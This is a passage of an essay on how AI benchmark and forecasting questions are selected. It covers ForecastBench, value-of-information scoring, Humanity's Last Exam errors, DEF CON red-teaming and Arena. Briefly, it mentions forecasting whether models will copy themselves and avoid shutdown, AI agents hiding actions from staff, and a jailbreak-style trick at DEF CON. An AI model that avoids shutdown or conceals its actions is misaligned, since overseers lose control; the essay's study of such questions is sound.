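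*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) filters the platforms' questions further. It started in September with open markets on Polymarket and Kalshi, and kept only those that would close within 14 days and were priced between 10% and 90%. A language model removed any with vague rules. More than nine in ten of the candidates from each platform were about sport, so the researchers used quotas to spread their final 150 questions over six subjects, but they could still choose only from what the platforms listed. The date and price filters would each have excluded a market on loss of control of AI by 2050 priced at 3%.

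These rules suit Tao and colleagues' purpose, which was to compare models and search engines on uncertain questions that would be answered soon. They found that every model they tested forecast less accurately than the market. Another problem with borrowed questions, raised by Paleka and colleagues, is that an AI system can copy the crowd's forecast. ForecastBench even includes the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a system improves on the crowd instead.

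Writing questions from news articles replaces the platforms' preferences with those of news editors, who rarely report that nothing happened. It can also produce questions that nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. One dataset includes a question about whether a body would be found in a bin on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of that dataset is similarly over-specific, though they acknowledge that this judgment is subjective.

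AI has caught up with skilled people on the questions these tests contain. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that the institute announced in July that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. In Metaculus' own summer competition, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, but Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes the difference as not statistically significant. Prediction markets also have a good record. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million resolved contracts on four platforms and found that events priced at a given probability happened about that often. All of these results cover only questions that were listed and settled.

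Performance on other kinds of question is less certain. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, about what would happen if something else happened first, when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Both people and machines have also repeatedly underestimated AI. Alexander lists among the failures a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of hard math problems, before the end of the year.

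AI forecasters remove one of the obstacles, because they will answer questions that human traders find boring. A civil servant can now ask one how likely people are to lose control of their institutions by 2050, and get a number and several pages of reasoning for very little money. But good scores on ForecastBench give her almost no reason to trust that number, because the benchmark tests forecasts that can be checked soon.

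## Choosing questions by how much their answers would matter

A civil servant who wants to know whether people will still control their institutions in 2050 could start with a question that resolves by 2030, but it is hard to choose one whose answer would help her predict 2050. Platforms favour questions that are clear, quick to resolve and popular, but the answer to such a question can still be useless for judging a distant danger. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed measuring how informative a question is, so that choosing one would depend less on an editor's hunch.

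Karger and colleagues describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. The question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070 is obviously relevant, but nobody can score the forecasts for decades. It is easy to score forecasts of whether an AI model will pass a particular programming test by 2030, but people disagree about what a pass would mean for the larger risk. They want teams to connect the two kinds of question in a conditional tree, a diagram in which each fork is an event that makes the final outcome more or less likely.

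They compare two trees that both end in an AI catastrophe. One starts with the programming test, and the probabilities at the ends of its branches range from 1% to 20%. The other starts with whether the Red Sox win baseball's World Series, and its two halves are identical because the result has no bearing on AI.

To score a fork, each member of a panel of superforecasters estimates the probability of the final outcome if the event happens and if it doesn't. The "Evidence Ratio" is the gap between the two average estimates, divided by the typical spread (standard deviation) of the estimates in each case. If the averages are 30% and 5%, and the spread is 10 points in both cases, the ratio is about 2.5. For the Red Sox example, it would be close to zero.

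But the ratio doesn't account for how likely the event is. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly increase anyone's estimate of the risk of nuclear extinction, but Karger and colleagues suggest a probability below 1 in 100,000, so the question would almost certainly resolve No and forecasters would learn very little from it. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely, at perhaps 1% to 10%, but would barely change the estimate. Karger and colleagues advise teams to look for events between these extremes.

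### Value of information

The Forecasting Research Institute's later studies include the event's probability in the score. This score, called value of information, is how much a person expects their belief about a final outcome to change once they learn the answer to a nearer-term question.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. She will raise her estimate of the risk to 30% if the event happens and lower it to 5% if it doesn't. Her expected shift is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points. The answer to a more popular question might move her estimate to 11% or 9% with equal probability, an expected shift of only 1 point.

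The institute's researchers use a logarithmic measure instead of percentage points, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If a person's estimate moves from *q* to *p*, the size of the change is

*D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* × log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the event has probability *c*, and the person's estimate would become *p*₁ if it happens and *p*₀ if it doesn't, then

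value of information = *c* × *D*(*p*₁, *q*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*p*₀, *q*).

The researchers then divide the result by the highest value possible for that person, which a question would reach only if its answer settled the final outcome. In the example, the first question scores 13.6% of the maximum and the popular one 0.17%. The first is therefore about 80 times as informative on this measure, but only eight times as informative in percentage points. For small changes, the logarithmic measure grows roughly with the square of the shift, so a question that moves people three times as far scores about nine times as high.

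### Questions from interviews

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested whether interviews with experts could produce more informative questions than forecasting platforms do. The final outcome they considered was human extinction caused by AI by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their own estimate of the risk and then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would substantially increase that estimate. The institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

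Staff turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about extinction from AI, spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used their answers to help choose which questions to study further. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes a question giving full judgments on 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

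Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. The average difference was even larger for questions resolving later, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

The highest score, 6.3% of the maximum, went to a question about whether AI systems would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050, without the world responding effectively. The highest-scoring platform question, on whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the alignment of superintelligent AI, scored 0.28%.

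The second-best question asked whether AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030. It would resolve Yes if, for example, AI systems in some country stopped at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Its average score was 3.55%, but most of that came from one superforecaster, who thought the event very unlikely but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without that person, the average would be about 0.5%, still higher than any platform question's score.

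The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers selected most of the interview questions partly because they had seemed informative, but chose the platform questions mainly by popularity. Some of the less popular questions among the 265 they collected from platforms might have scored well. A fairer test would select both sets in the same way.

That selection was unreliable. The one-minute round eliminated the question about a million deaths, which got the highest score when the researchers brought it back for a later survey. At this stage, the researchers replaced the experts with colleagues who knew the experts' views well. Among questions resolving by 2030, these stand-ins tended to prefer the ones the experts later found least informative.

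The interviews revealed subjects that the platforms had neglected. Harms caused by AI accounted for 20% of the topic labels on the interview questions and 7% of those on the platform questions. A member of the research team also compared 31 ideas about alignment with existing platform questions, and judged that only two were mostly or completely covered. These ratings are one person's opinion, but the interviews show that some people wanted these questions asked. The amount of work involved is a plausible reason why platforms lacked them, because the method took more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers.

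All of these scores depend on people predicting how they would change their minds. Forecasters often struggled with this at first. For example, someone might put the risk of extinction at 1%, but also think that an event has a 20% chance of happening and would raise the risk to 10%. That event alone contributes 20% × 10%, or 2%, so the total risk can't be 1%. The survey flagged such answers and asked people to revise them. But no consistency check can show whether people would react as they predicted, and the first questions don't resolve until 2030.

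### Questions that could settle a disagreement

An informative answer can bring two people's estimates closer or push them further apart. The institute's other measure, value of discrimination, is how much two people disagree now minus how much they can expect to disagree once the question resolves. It measures disagreement by how much each would gain from adopting the other's estimate if the other were right. It uses a compromise between their two estimates as the probability of the event.

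Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about the growth, which the first considers 1% likely and the second 44%. In 2030 they will agree almost completely about the risk, whether or not the growth has happened, so the question of whether it will happen scores 99% of the maximum.

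A question can also have a negative score. McCaslin and colleagues asked about a future in which, by 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and well aligned. On average, this would raise the concerned experts' estimates of extinction risk by half and lower the sceptical superforecasters' estimates by a fifth. The superforecasters may have assumed that such a world would have no highly capable AI.

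*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in which 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics looked for questions that would bring their views closer together. The project followed the 2022 tournament that Ezra Karger discussed in his interview. Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would change somebody's mind about the risk. Staff chose 33 for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour.

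One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the expected gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The researchers suggest that events by 2030 may be too early to reveal much about 2100, or that there are better questions nobody thought of.

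Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31, and both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well. Even so, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, partly because governments and the public had begun taking AI more seriously. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) later returned to the limits of adversarial collaboration.

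Some familiar questions had no value on this measure. The median member of each group expected to learn nothing about catastrophe from whether American economic growth averaged at least 4% a year until 2030, or whether the US government required testing of AI systems before their release. These were ten-minute judgments, and different wording might have produced different answers. Both questions also matter for other reasons. For example, a company planning its next release needs to know whether testing will become compulsory.

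For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics cared most about whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the worried group about whether well-known alignment researchers would become less worried. This makes sense, since trusted colleagues would presumably have a reason for changing their minds. But a platform that ranked questions purely by value of information could end up asking mostly about its own experts' opinions, without learning from the answers why those opinions had changed.

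### Questions written by AI

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could make the process cheaper by helping to write or filter questions. In late 2025 Good Judgment, the forecasting company, gave four leading chatbots a detailed prompt and asked them for questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. Adler (2025), in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions*, was unimpressed:

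- ChatGPT favoured questions about action by the United Nations, although Russia can veto anything important in the Security Council.
- Gemini assumed that exact casualty figures and troop positions would be available.
- Claude asked about a 50% change in sanctions without explaining how to measure them.
- Grok often wrote questions that nobody could resolve until long after the fighting had ended.

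ChatGPT's questions have little value under the formula for value of information because they are about events that are almost certain not to happen. Learning that such an event didn't happen hardly changes anyone's beliefs. The other three chatbots' mistakes would make their questions hard to answer at all, or to answer in time.

Adler leads Good Judgment's question team and admits a personal interest in whether AI can do the job. The article also gives no scores, and the test didn't compare the chatbots' questions with a set written by people. The test is weak evidence about current models, and Adler expected chatbots to improve. By early 2026, one AI system was producing questions that resolved without problems more often than those on Metaculus. But its developers designed it to test AI forecasters and hadn't tried to make the answers useful to anyone else.

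In a later experiment, the experimenter asked directly for useful questions. An AI system broke 12 broad questions he had written about AI strategy into narrower ones that forecasters could answer, and he picked the three most promising results for each. AI did most of the writing, but one person still decided the topics and which questions to keep.

### Who chooses what counts as informative

Someone has to choose the final outcome before questions can be scored, so a score still depends on human judgment, though it may seem more neutral than an editor. McCaslin and colleagues defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Their definition excludes gradual loss of control, as does the institute's definition of existential catastrophe.

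A forecasting question can be very informative about one final outcome and useless for another. Suppose a question asks whether most ministries will be unable to reverse decisions made by their AI systems by 2035, and a forecaster thinks this is 20% likely. She puts the risk of extinction at 10% whether or not this happens, so the question has no value of information for extinction. But she would raise her estimate of a permanent loss of control from 20% to 60% if it happened and lower it to 10% if it didn't, an expected shift of 16 percentage points.

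Whoever runs the process also chooses whose beliefs to measure. McCaslin and colleagues put some of the same questions to 11 experts who were worried about AI, although only four to six of them answered any one question. The two groups' scores, as a percentage of the maximum, differed widely:

| Question | Sceptical superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030? | 3.55% | 1.26% |
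| Will experts think by 2030 that pathogens able to cause extinction are feasible and affordable? | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Will AI match human intelligence by 2040? (from Metaculus) | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| Will there be no highly capable, well-aligned AI by 2070? | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Of the 13 questions that both superforecasters and experts judged, the Metaculus question ranked 12th by the superforecasters' scores and third by the experts' scores. The finding that interviews produce better questions than platforms is based only on the superforecasters' scores. The experts judged only two platform questions, too few to show whether they would agree. Both groups were small, so the differences between individual questions could also be due to chance.

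Past accuracy is not enough to decide whose beliefs to use. On the 38 short-range questions the institute checked from its 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and both underestimated AI progress.

Open Philanthropy, which funded both of the institute's studies, also had some influence over who took part. Its recommendations helped the researchers find experts to interview for the first study, and its staff suggested many of the worried participants for the second. Of the 21 experts in the first study, 13 put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%, whereas the median expert in the 2022 tournament had said 3%. McCaslin and colleagues had tried to recruit people with a range of views, and they added the three superforecasters because the group was so worried. They say their experts weren't representative. There is no sign that Open Philanthropy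 chose or rejected any question, but a funder can influence which questions look important by helping to choose the participants.

Even a perfect measure of how much questions change beliefs would not show which ones are useful for making decisions. If a government will act whenever the risk of catastrophe is above 4%, the question that would move the forecaster from 10% to either 30% or 5% would not change what the government does. Karger and colleagues proposed randomised trials to test whether policymakers update their views faster when they get forecasts from well-designed trees than when they get forecasts from ordinary platform questions. The 2024 study didn't include such a trial, so its results show only which questions the forecasters and experts found informative.

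The scores still have an advantage over an editor's unexplained preference, because other people can recalculate them. The institute has published its formulas, survey data and a calculator. A critic who cares more about loss of control than extinction could survey different people about the same questions, with loss of control as the final outcome, and show which questions move up the list. The critic would have to pay for the new survey, though, and could rescore only the questions that somebody had already written.

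## Whether open and adversarial question-sourcing widens what is asked

Many benchmarks and forecasting platforms now invite outsiders to submit questions, so a critic who notices a missing question can propose it, though the organisers must accept it. Some especially look for questions that current models get wrong. Whether either practice reduces the organisers' control over what is asked depends on three things that people often confuse: who may submit a question, who sets the topics and acceptance rules, and whether the organisers keep a question because models fail it.

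Suppose the company that sells the companion chatbot invites anyone to write test questions for cash prizes under three headings: false statements, insults and leaks of private information. Thousands of people take part, but someone who worries about emotional attachment can't submit a question about it because it fits none of the headings. If the company then keeps only the questions its chatbot fails, the test becomes harder but still covers only those three topics.

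### Searching a list and adding to it

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) distinguishes searching from expansion. Every safety benchmark works from a stated list of harms, kinds of attack and settings. Searching means finding more ways to trigger a harm on the list, while expansion means adding something the list leaves out.

Several studies have found that automated attackers discover more weaknesses than people do, faster and for less money. Some readers have concluded that human testers are becoming dispensable, but Gaikwad replies that these studies compare only how well each searches. A program that keeps rewriting prompts until one works cannot detect that the list of things to test for is missing an entry.

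Cryptography offers a precedent. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged a system by its mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and exploited staff procedures rather than broken mathematics. Researchers with other backgrounds later showed that an attacker could recover a secret key by timing a device or measuring how much current it drew. Similarly, from 1977 to 1993 the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, and measuring the men more carefully would not have shown how the drugs affected women.

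Gaikwad also ran a small experiment, giving a small Llama model 75 harmful requests from the standard HarmBench collection in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in 375 attempts in the other languages. Another model judged the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones. The statistical test also treats the 375 attempts as independent, although they are the same 75 requests in five languages, so it makes the result look more certain than it is.

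A more basic limit is that the experiment took its harms from HarmBench's list, so it added languages but no new harms. Its results show that a test can miss failures when the setting changes, but not that outsiders think of harms that developers have overlooked. Gaikwad names results that would count against the theory, including an automated attacker that works from an English list and finds locally specific harms as often as the people who live with them do.

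Gaikwad proposes measuring expansion by how quickly testers raise kinds of harm that nobody had catalogued. By that standard, a large number of participants does not by itself show expansion.

### What happened when anyone could take part

BIG-bench was an ambitious early attempt to let researchers at large write a benchmark. About 450 authors at 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks (Srivastava, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022, *Beyond the Imitation Game*). The organisers, many of them at Google, reviewed proposals in public on a code-sharing site and wanted tasks that the models of the day could not do. They set no fixed list of topics, and contributors sent in tests of chess, childhood development and social bias, as well as one in which models had to name a film from a row of emoji.

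This widened what researchers asked. But a second group, again mostly at Google, then picked about two dozen tasks on which models had not yet beaten the average human rater, and called the set BIG-Bench Hard. To qualify, a task needed a human score for comparison and an answer that was easy to mark. None of the chosen tasks tests social bias. Many developers went on to report scores on this smaller set, so the people who selected it influenced later model comparisons more than most of the 450 contributors did.

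At the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, members of the public could attack AI models. According to the transparency report that Humane Intelligence published in 2024, 2,244 people tested eight language models in more than 17,000 conversations. Each participant had 50 minutes and earned points by completing challenges. The organisers had set the 21 challenges beforehand, drawing on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. One challenge was to make a model get its sums wrong, and Bloomberg reported that a student did this by persuading a model that 9 + 10 = 21 was an inside joke between them.

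The event was open at the first stage but closed at the second. A participant who discovered a new kind of harm would have earned nothing for it unless it fitted a challenge, and the 50-minute limit gave her good reason to move on. The event added no official category to its list. The conversations show how ordinary people phrase an attack, which specialists might not guess. The organisers also released data that other researchers can search for harms outside the 21 challenges.

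Arena, the voting site whose leaderboard settles many bets about AI models, sets no topics and lets visitors type whatever they like. Its operators later sorted the prompts into categories such as coding, creative writing and individual languages, so visitors' interests shaped the categories. But a vote records only which answer someone preferred at the time. Votes can't show whether a chatbot would make visitors lonelier over six months, and an answer that flatters them may well win.

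Developers also found ways to gain from an open test without choosing any of the questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants of its models on the site before it released Llama 4. A developer that does this can publish only the best score. If all 27 variants are equally good and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average.

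Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, which would help them train models to please its visitors. The operators disputed several of the figures and said any developer could ask for private tests. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer with a commercial interest in the complaint. Still, the operators did not deny that private testing took place, and the practice shows that a company can influence the result of a test whose questions it does not control.

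Weval, launched in 2025 by a nonprofit called the Collective Intelligence Project, lets contributors set topics as well as write questions. A contributor drafts a "blueprint", a set of prompts with a description of what a good answer must contain, and the platform runs it on many models. Contributors have used it to test knowledge of the African human-rights charter and advice for Indian farmers. Both are new settings, and a company would be unlikely to include a test like the first in an announcement. Staff decide what the public site features, but the software is open, so a group they turned away could run its blueprint elsewhere.

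This freedom makes quality uneven. A blueprint may come from a team of lawyers or from an enthusiast who spent an afternoon on it, and a language model does much of the marking. Developers can also ignore the results.

Manifold is the most open of the platforms, since any user can create a forecasting market. Yet it is not full of the AI-risk questions that other platforms lack, which suggests that editors' vetoes are not the main reason forecasting platforms neglect them. In ForecastBench's sample, science and technology made up a smaller share of the questions on Manifold than on Metaculus, even though Metaculus has moderators. Anyone could have posted on Manifold the alignment questions that McCaslin and colleagues found missing from forecasting platforms, but turning a vague worry into a question with clear resolution criteria is slow work, and a user who does it can't be sure that anybody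 will bet.

### From 70,000 attempts to one exam

Humanity's Last Exam combines an open call for questions with a rule that models must fail them. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, wanted questions at the edge of human knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a $500,000 prize fund that paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors could also become co-authors of the paper, and nearly 1,000 people from about 50 countries did.

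| Stage | Rule | What went through |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | A short answer that a computer can check, or multiple choice | More than 70,000 attempts |
| Model filter | Leading models must fail; on multiple choice, one may succeed | About 13,000 questions |
| Expert review and approval | Reviewers grade and improve questions; organisers make the final choice | 2,500 questions |

The organisers barred questions about weapons of mass destruction, questions of morality and open-ended questions. The first ban is easy to defend, since a public exam on making weapons would help people who want to make them. The other two exist because the organisers wanted to mark answers automatically. Together, the bans meant that almost nobody could use this very open competition to propose a test of whether a model does harm. They excluded, for example, a question about how a chatbot should answer a lonely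 user.

Mathematics makes up 41% of the final exam, biology and medicine 11%, computer science 10%, and physics 9%. The humanities and social sciences together make up 9%. A historian may know many questions that a model would get wrong, but the best of them rarely have a one-line answer. The other popular general-knowledge tests that Baack and colleagues examined are also weighted toward mathematics and science.

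A thousand contributors produced much harder questions, some of them very obscure, in a fairly familiar set of subjects. The organisers have started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep updating, but new questions collected under the same rules would have the same gaps.

### Why wrong answers get through

A filter that keeps questions models get wrong also keeps questions whose official answer is wrong. If a model answers such a question correctly, the filter marks the answer wrong and keeps the question.

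The filter can raise the share of questions with wrong official answers. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and all 3,500 of these passed the filter, they would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. The true share is unknown, and many of the attempts were probably new versions of a question that models had just answered correctly. An author could keep rewording such a question until the models failed, and could make them fail by making it ambiguous.

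Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam were supposed to catch mistakes, but the rules did not require them to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes, and questions this hard often take much longer. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* connects this rule with the errors FutureHouse found when it compared the official answers with published research.

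One of FutureHouse's examples asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and each lasted a few thousandths of a second. FutureHouse objected that nobody counts these atoms as part of the Earth's matter and that oganesson would probably be a solid anyway. It is a trick question, and a model that knows enough chemistry to rule out oganesson for these reasons could be marked wrong.

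Phan and colleagues responded with their own audits. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers overall and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health, the area FutureHouse had criticised. The organisers regard this as normal for expert-level benchmarks. Their 18% and FutureHouse's 29% aren't directly comparable, because FutureHouse used an AI system to search the literature before people reviewed the results, and the subjects were not quite the same. An expert who disagrees may also be mistaken. Even so, 18% is a lot for an exam that people use to compare models whose scores differ by a few points.

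A larger repair came from Alibaba, whose Qwen models are tested on the exam. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some revisions corrected wrong answers, while others fixed only unclear wording or faulty explanations. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong.

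Those gains suggest that the models had been losing marks for correct answers, but they are not fully independent evidence, because the team also used models' answers to help decide which questions were faulty. If a reviewer favoured the answer that several models agreed on, the models would do better on the revised question.

The repair also narrowed the exam, whether or not Alibaba intended it. Zhai and colleagues attempted revisions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle what is correct. They put questions from fields with less certain answers in the unresolved group. Using only the first two groups therefore makes the exam more accurate but leaves even less of the humanities in it.

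Errors in official answers matter more as models improve. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. If 15.4% of the official answers were wrong and the model gave none of those wrong answers, the errors would account for about 60% of its lost marks. The exam's makers have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes HLE-Diamond in the current index and lists the original exam as a legacy test.

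### What a filter throws away

Samuel Bowman and George Dahl objected to this kind of filter in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), four years before Humanity's Last Exam. Correcting the answers would not resolve their objection. They argue that the filter removes questions that test what the filtering model already does well, even if those skills are essential to the task. The remaining questions concentrate on one model's weaknesses, so even if they are hard, they no longer represent the task, and a score on them doesn't show how well a model performs it.

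The same practice could cause a safety test to miss a serious failure. Suppose the chatbot company has 200 questions about users who mention suicide, and its current model handles 190 of them well. The company keeps only the ten questions the model fails and replaces the rest with new questions about insults, which the model handles badly. A year later it trains a new model that is worse at recognising suicidal users. The original 200 questions would have revealed this, but the ten it kept may not.

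Using models to filter questions also puts those models at a disadvantage. The models that screened Humanity's Last Exam were bound to score poorly at first, because the organisers had discarded nearly every question those models could answer. Their low scores at launch therefore show that the filter worked, but are weaker evidence of how far the models were from expert knowledge in general.

There is still a good case for such filters, since questions that every leading model can answer don't help a buyer choose a model. Bowman and Dahl's objection applies most strongly when people treat the filtered test as a full measure of a skill. A company could avoid the problem by keeping its old questions as a separate check and using the difficult ones only to compare models.

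### Easy questions that models fail

Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 24 November 2026) uses a model filter to look for a different sort of weakness, in questions that most people can answer easily but leading models sometimes get wrong. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

Google's researchers started with posts on X and Reddit about models' silly mistakes. They added examples from public lists of failures and from elementary exams until they had 500, then sorted these into 23 basic abilities. The public therefore helped to choose the topics, though mostly without knowing it. The researchers then wrote new questions for each ability. A question qualified if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, the task was simple, people could relate to it, and a failure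 had "shock value".

This is a much weaker filter than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. Suppose all five models answer a question correctly 98% of the time, independently on each attempt. The chance of at least one mistake in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and a single mistake could be enough to let the question in. A question with a wrong official answer would also get in, as before, but a reviewer could catch an error in something like a count of coffee mugs within a few seconds.

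The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four variations. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one attempt. When a model had to be right on repeated attempts at every variation in a group, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

The exam tests whether a model gets easy questions right every time, which other benchmarks tend to miss. This reliability matters to a company that wants a model to process invoices all night, and a test that rewards one correct answer can't measure it. The exam is less effective at finding new harms. Its topics come from mistakes that look funny in a screenshot, and it only uses questions with text answers that can be marked objectively. Both limits would exclude a conversation that slowly makes someone dependent on a chatbot. Three of the 23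 abilities, including reasoning by analogy, ended up with no questions.

Google controlled the topics, the wording and the final selection, and two of the five models in the filter were its own. This could have helped or hurt Google's models. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a competitor's model came first, with 92.4% on the strict measure. That result somewhat eases the suspicion that a seller's test will favor its own products, but it can't show whether other topics would have suited Google's models even less.

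Google is also running a public contest until 15 December for new questions that current models fail. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, describes the prizes as $50,000 worth of merchandise and expects winning entries to help shape later versions. He notes that Google has published 112 of the exam's questions and keeps 432 private. Keeping them private makes it harder for developers to train on the exam, but also for outsiders to check whether Google's answers are right or its choice of questions is fair. As at DEF CON, the organisers set the criteria for judging the questions contestants propose.

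### Critics with their own test

Critics can bypass the organisers by running their own test. Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on the practical details of casting a ballot. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

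None of the main risks in the five companies' safety frameworks covers an error like a wrong registration deadline, which doesn't kill thousands of people and can occur without anyone manipulating anyone. Yet it can keep someone from voting, and a correction after election day comes too late. The nonprofit could test for it without a developer agreeing that the harm was serious, because anyone can ask a public chatbot how to vote.

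The critics also had an agenda, since a group that wants to draw attention to bad election information has a reason to pick questions that chatbots are likely to get wrong. The headline rate depends on which questions are picked, just as a company's score does. Voting rules have official answers, so an outsider can check any answer that is disputed. Anthropic raised a different objection, that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

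A larger test makes it less likely that the nonprofit's result came only from an unlucky or hostile choice of questions. *CIVI* (2026) put 4,097 questions about civic information to ten models. People also answered 150 of these and got 92.7% right, while the best model on the same 150, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.3%. The questions and chatbots differed from NPR's, so the error rates can't be compared.

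The designs differ most in who could say no:

| Design | New topics | Quality | Who kept the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench | Many, but few reached the popular short version | Public review of each task | The organisers, then whoever made the short version |
| Arena | Everyday uses; poor at showing slow harms | Votes measure preference, and private tests can distort rankings | The operators; developers choose which private variants to release |
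| DEF CON event | No new official category | Varied attacks, but only 50 minutes each | The organisers |
| Weval | Local and specialist subjects | Uneven | Staff on the public site; nobody elsewhere |
| Manifold | Almost anything, though few of the missing AI risks | Very uneven | Usually the user who creates the market |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Harder questions in mostly familiar subjects | Many disputed answers | The organisers |
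| Humanity's First Exam | Consistency on easy tasks | Easy to check, but mostly private | Google's researchers |
| Voting-logistics test | A harm that the company frameworks leave out | Checkable answers; a dispute about test conditions | The nonprofit |

A veto over questions doesn't always make a test narrower. BIG-bench's organisers had one and still accepted a wide range of subjects, because they had set out to find them. Manifold had no veto, but that didn't provide the time or money needed to write good questions about AI risk. When organisers fixed the categories in advance, as at DEF CON, adding people mostly led to more searching within those categories.

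Critics who run their own tests have the most freedom to choose their questions, but only about systems they can access. The nonprofit could question seven chatbots because their developers had already released them, but it could not have tested whether an AI agent inside one of those companies was hiding its actions from the staff. An outsider needs the company's permission to do that, as METR did when it examined the agents that four developers use internally.

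## When leaving a question out is justified, and who should decide

A company that refuses to let outsiders test its internal AI agents may be protecting trade secrets, or it may prefer not to know what they would find. Outsiders usually can't tell which, and the company rarely has to explain. The case against this arrangement has five steps:

1. The results of tests and forecasts guide decisions that affect many people.
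2. Risks that nobody asks about get less protection.
3. The organisations that choose the questions gain from some of the omissions.
4. The people who would suffer the harm have no say in the choice.
5. So somebody outside those organisations should be able to hold them to account for what they leave out.

A company could justifiably leave out questions about attachment to chatbots, for example, if it gave an outside body a convincing reason.

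### Objections to each step

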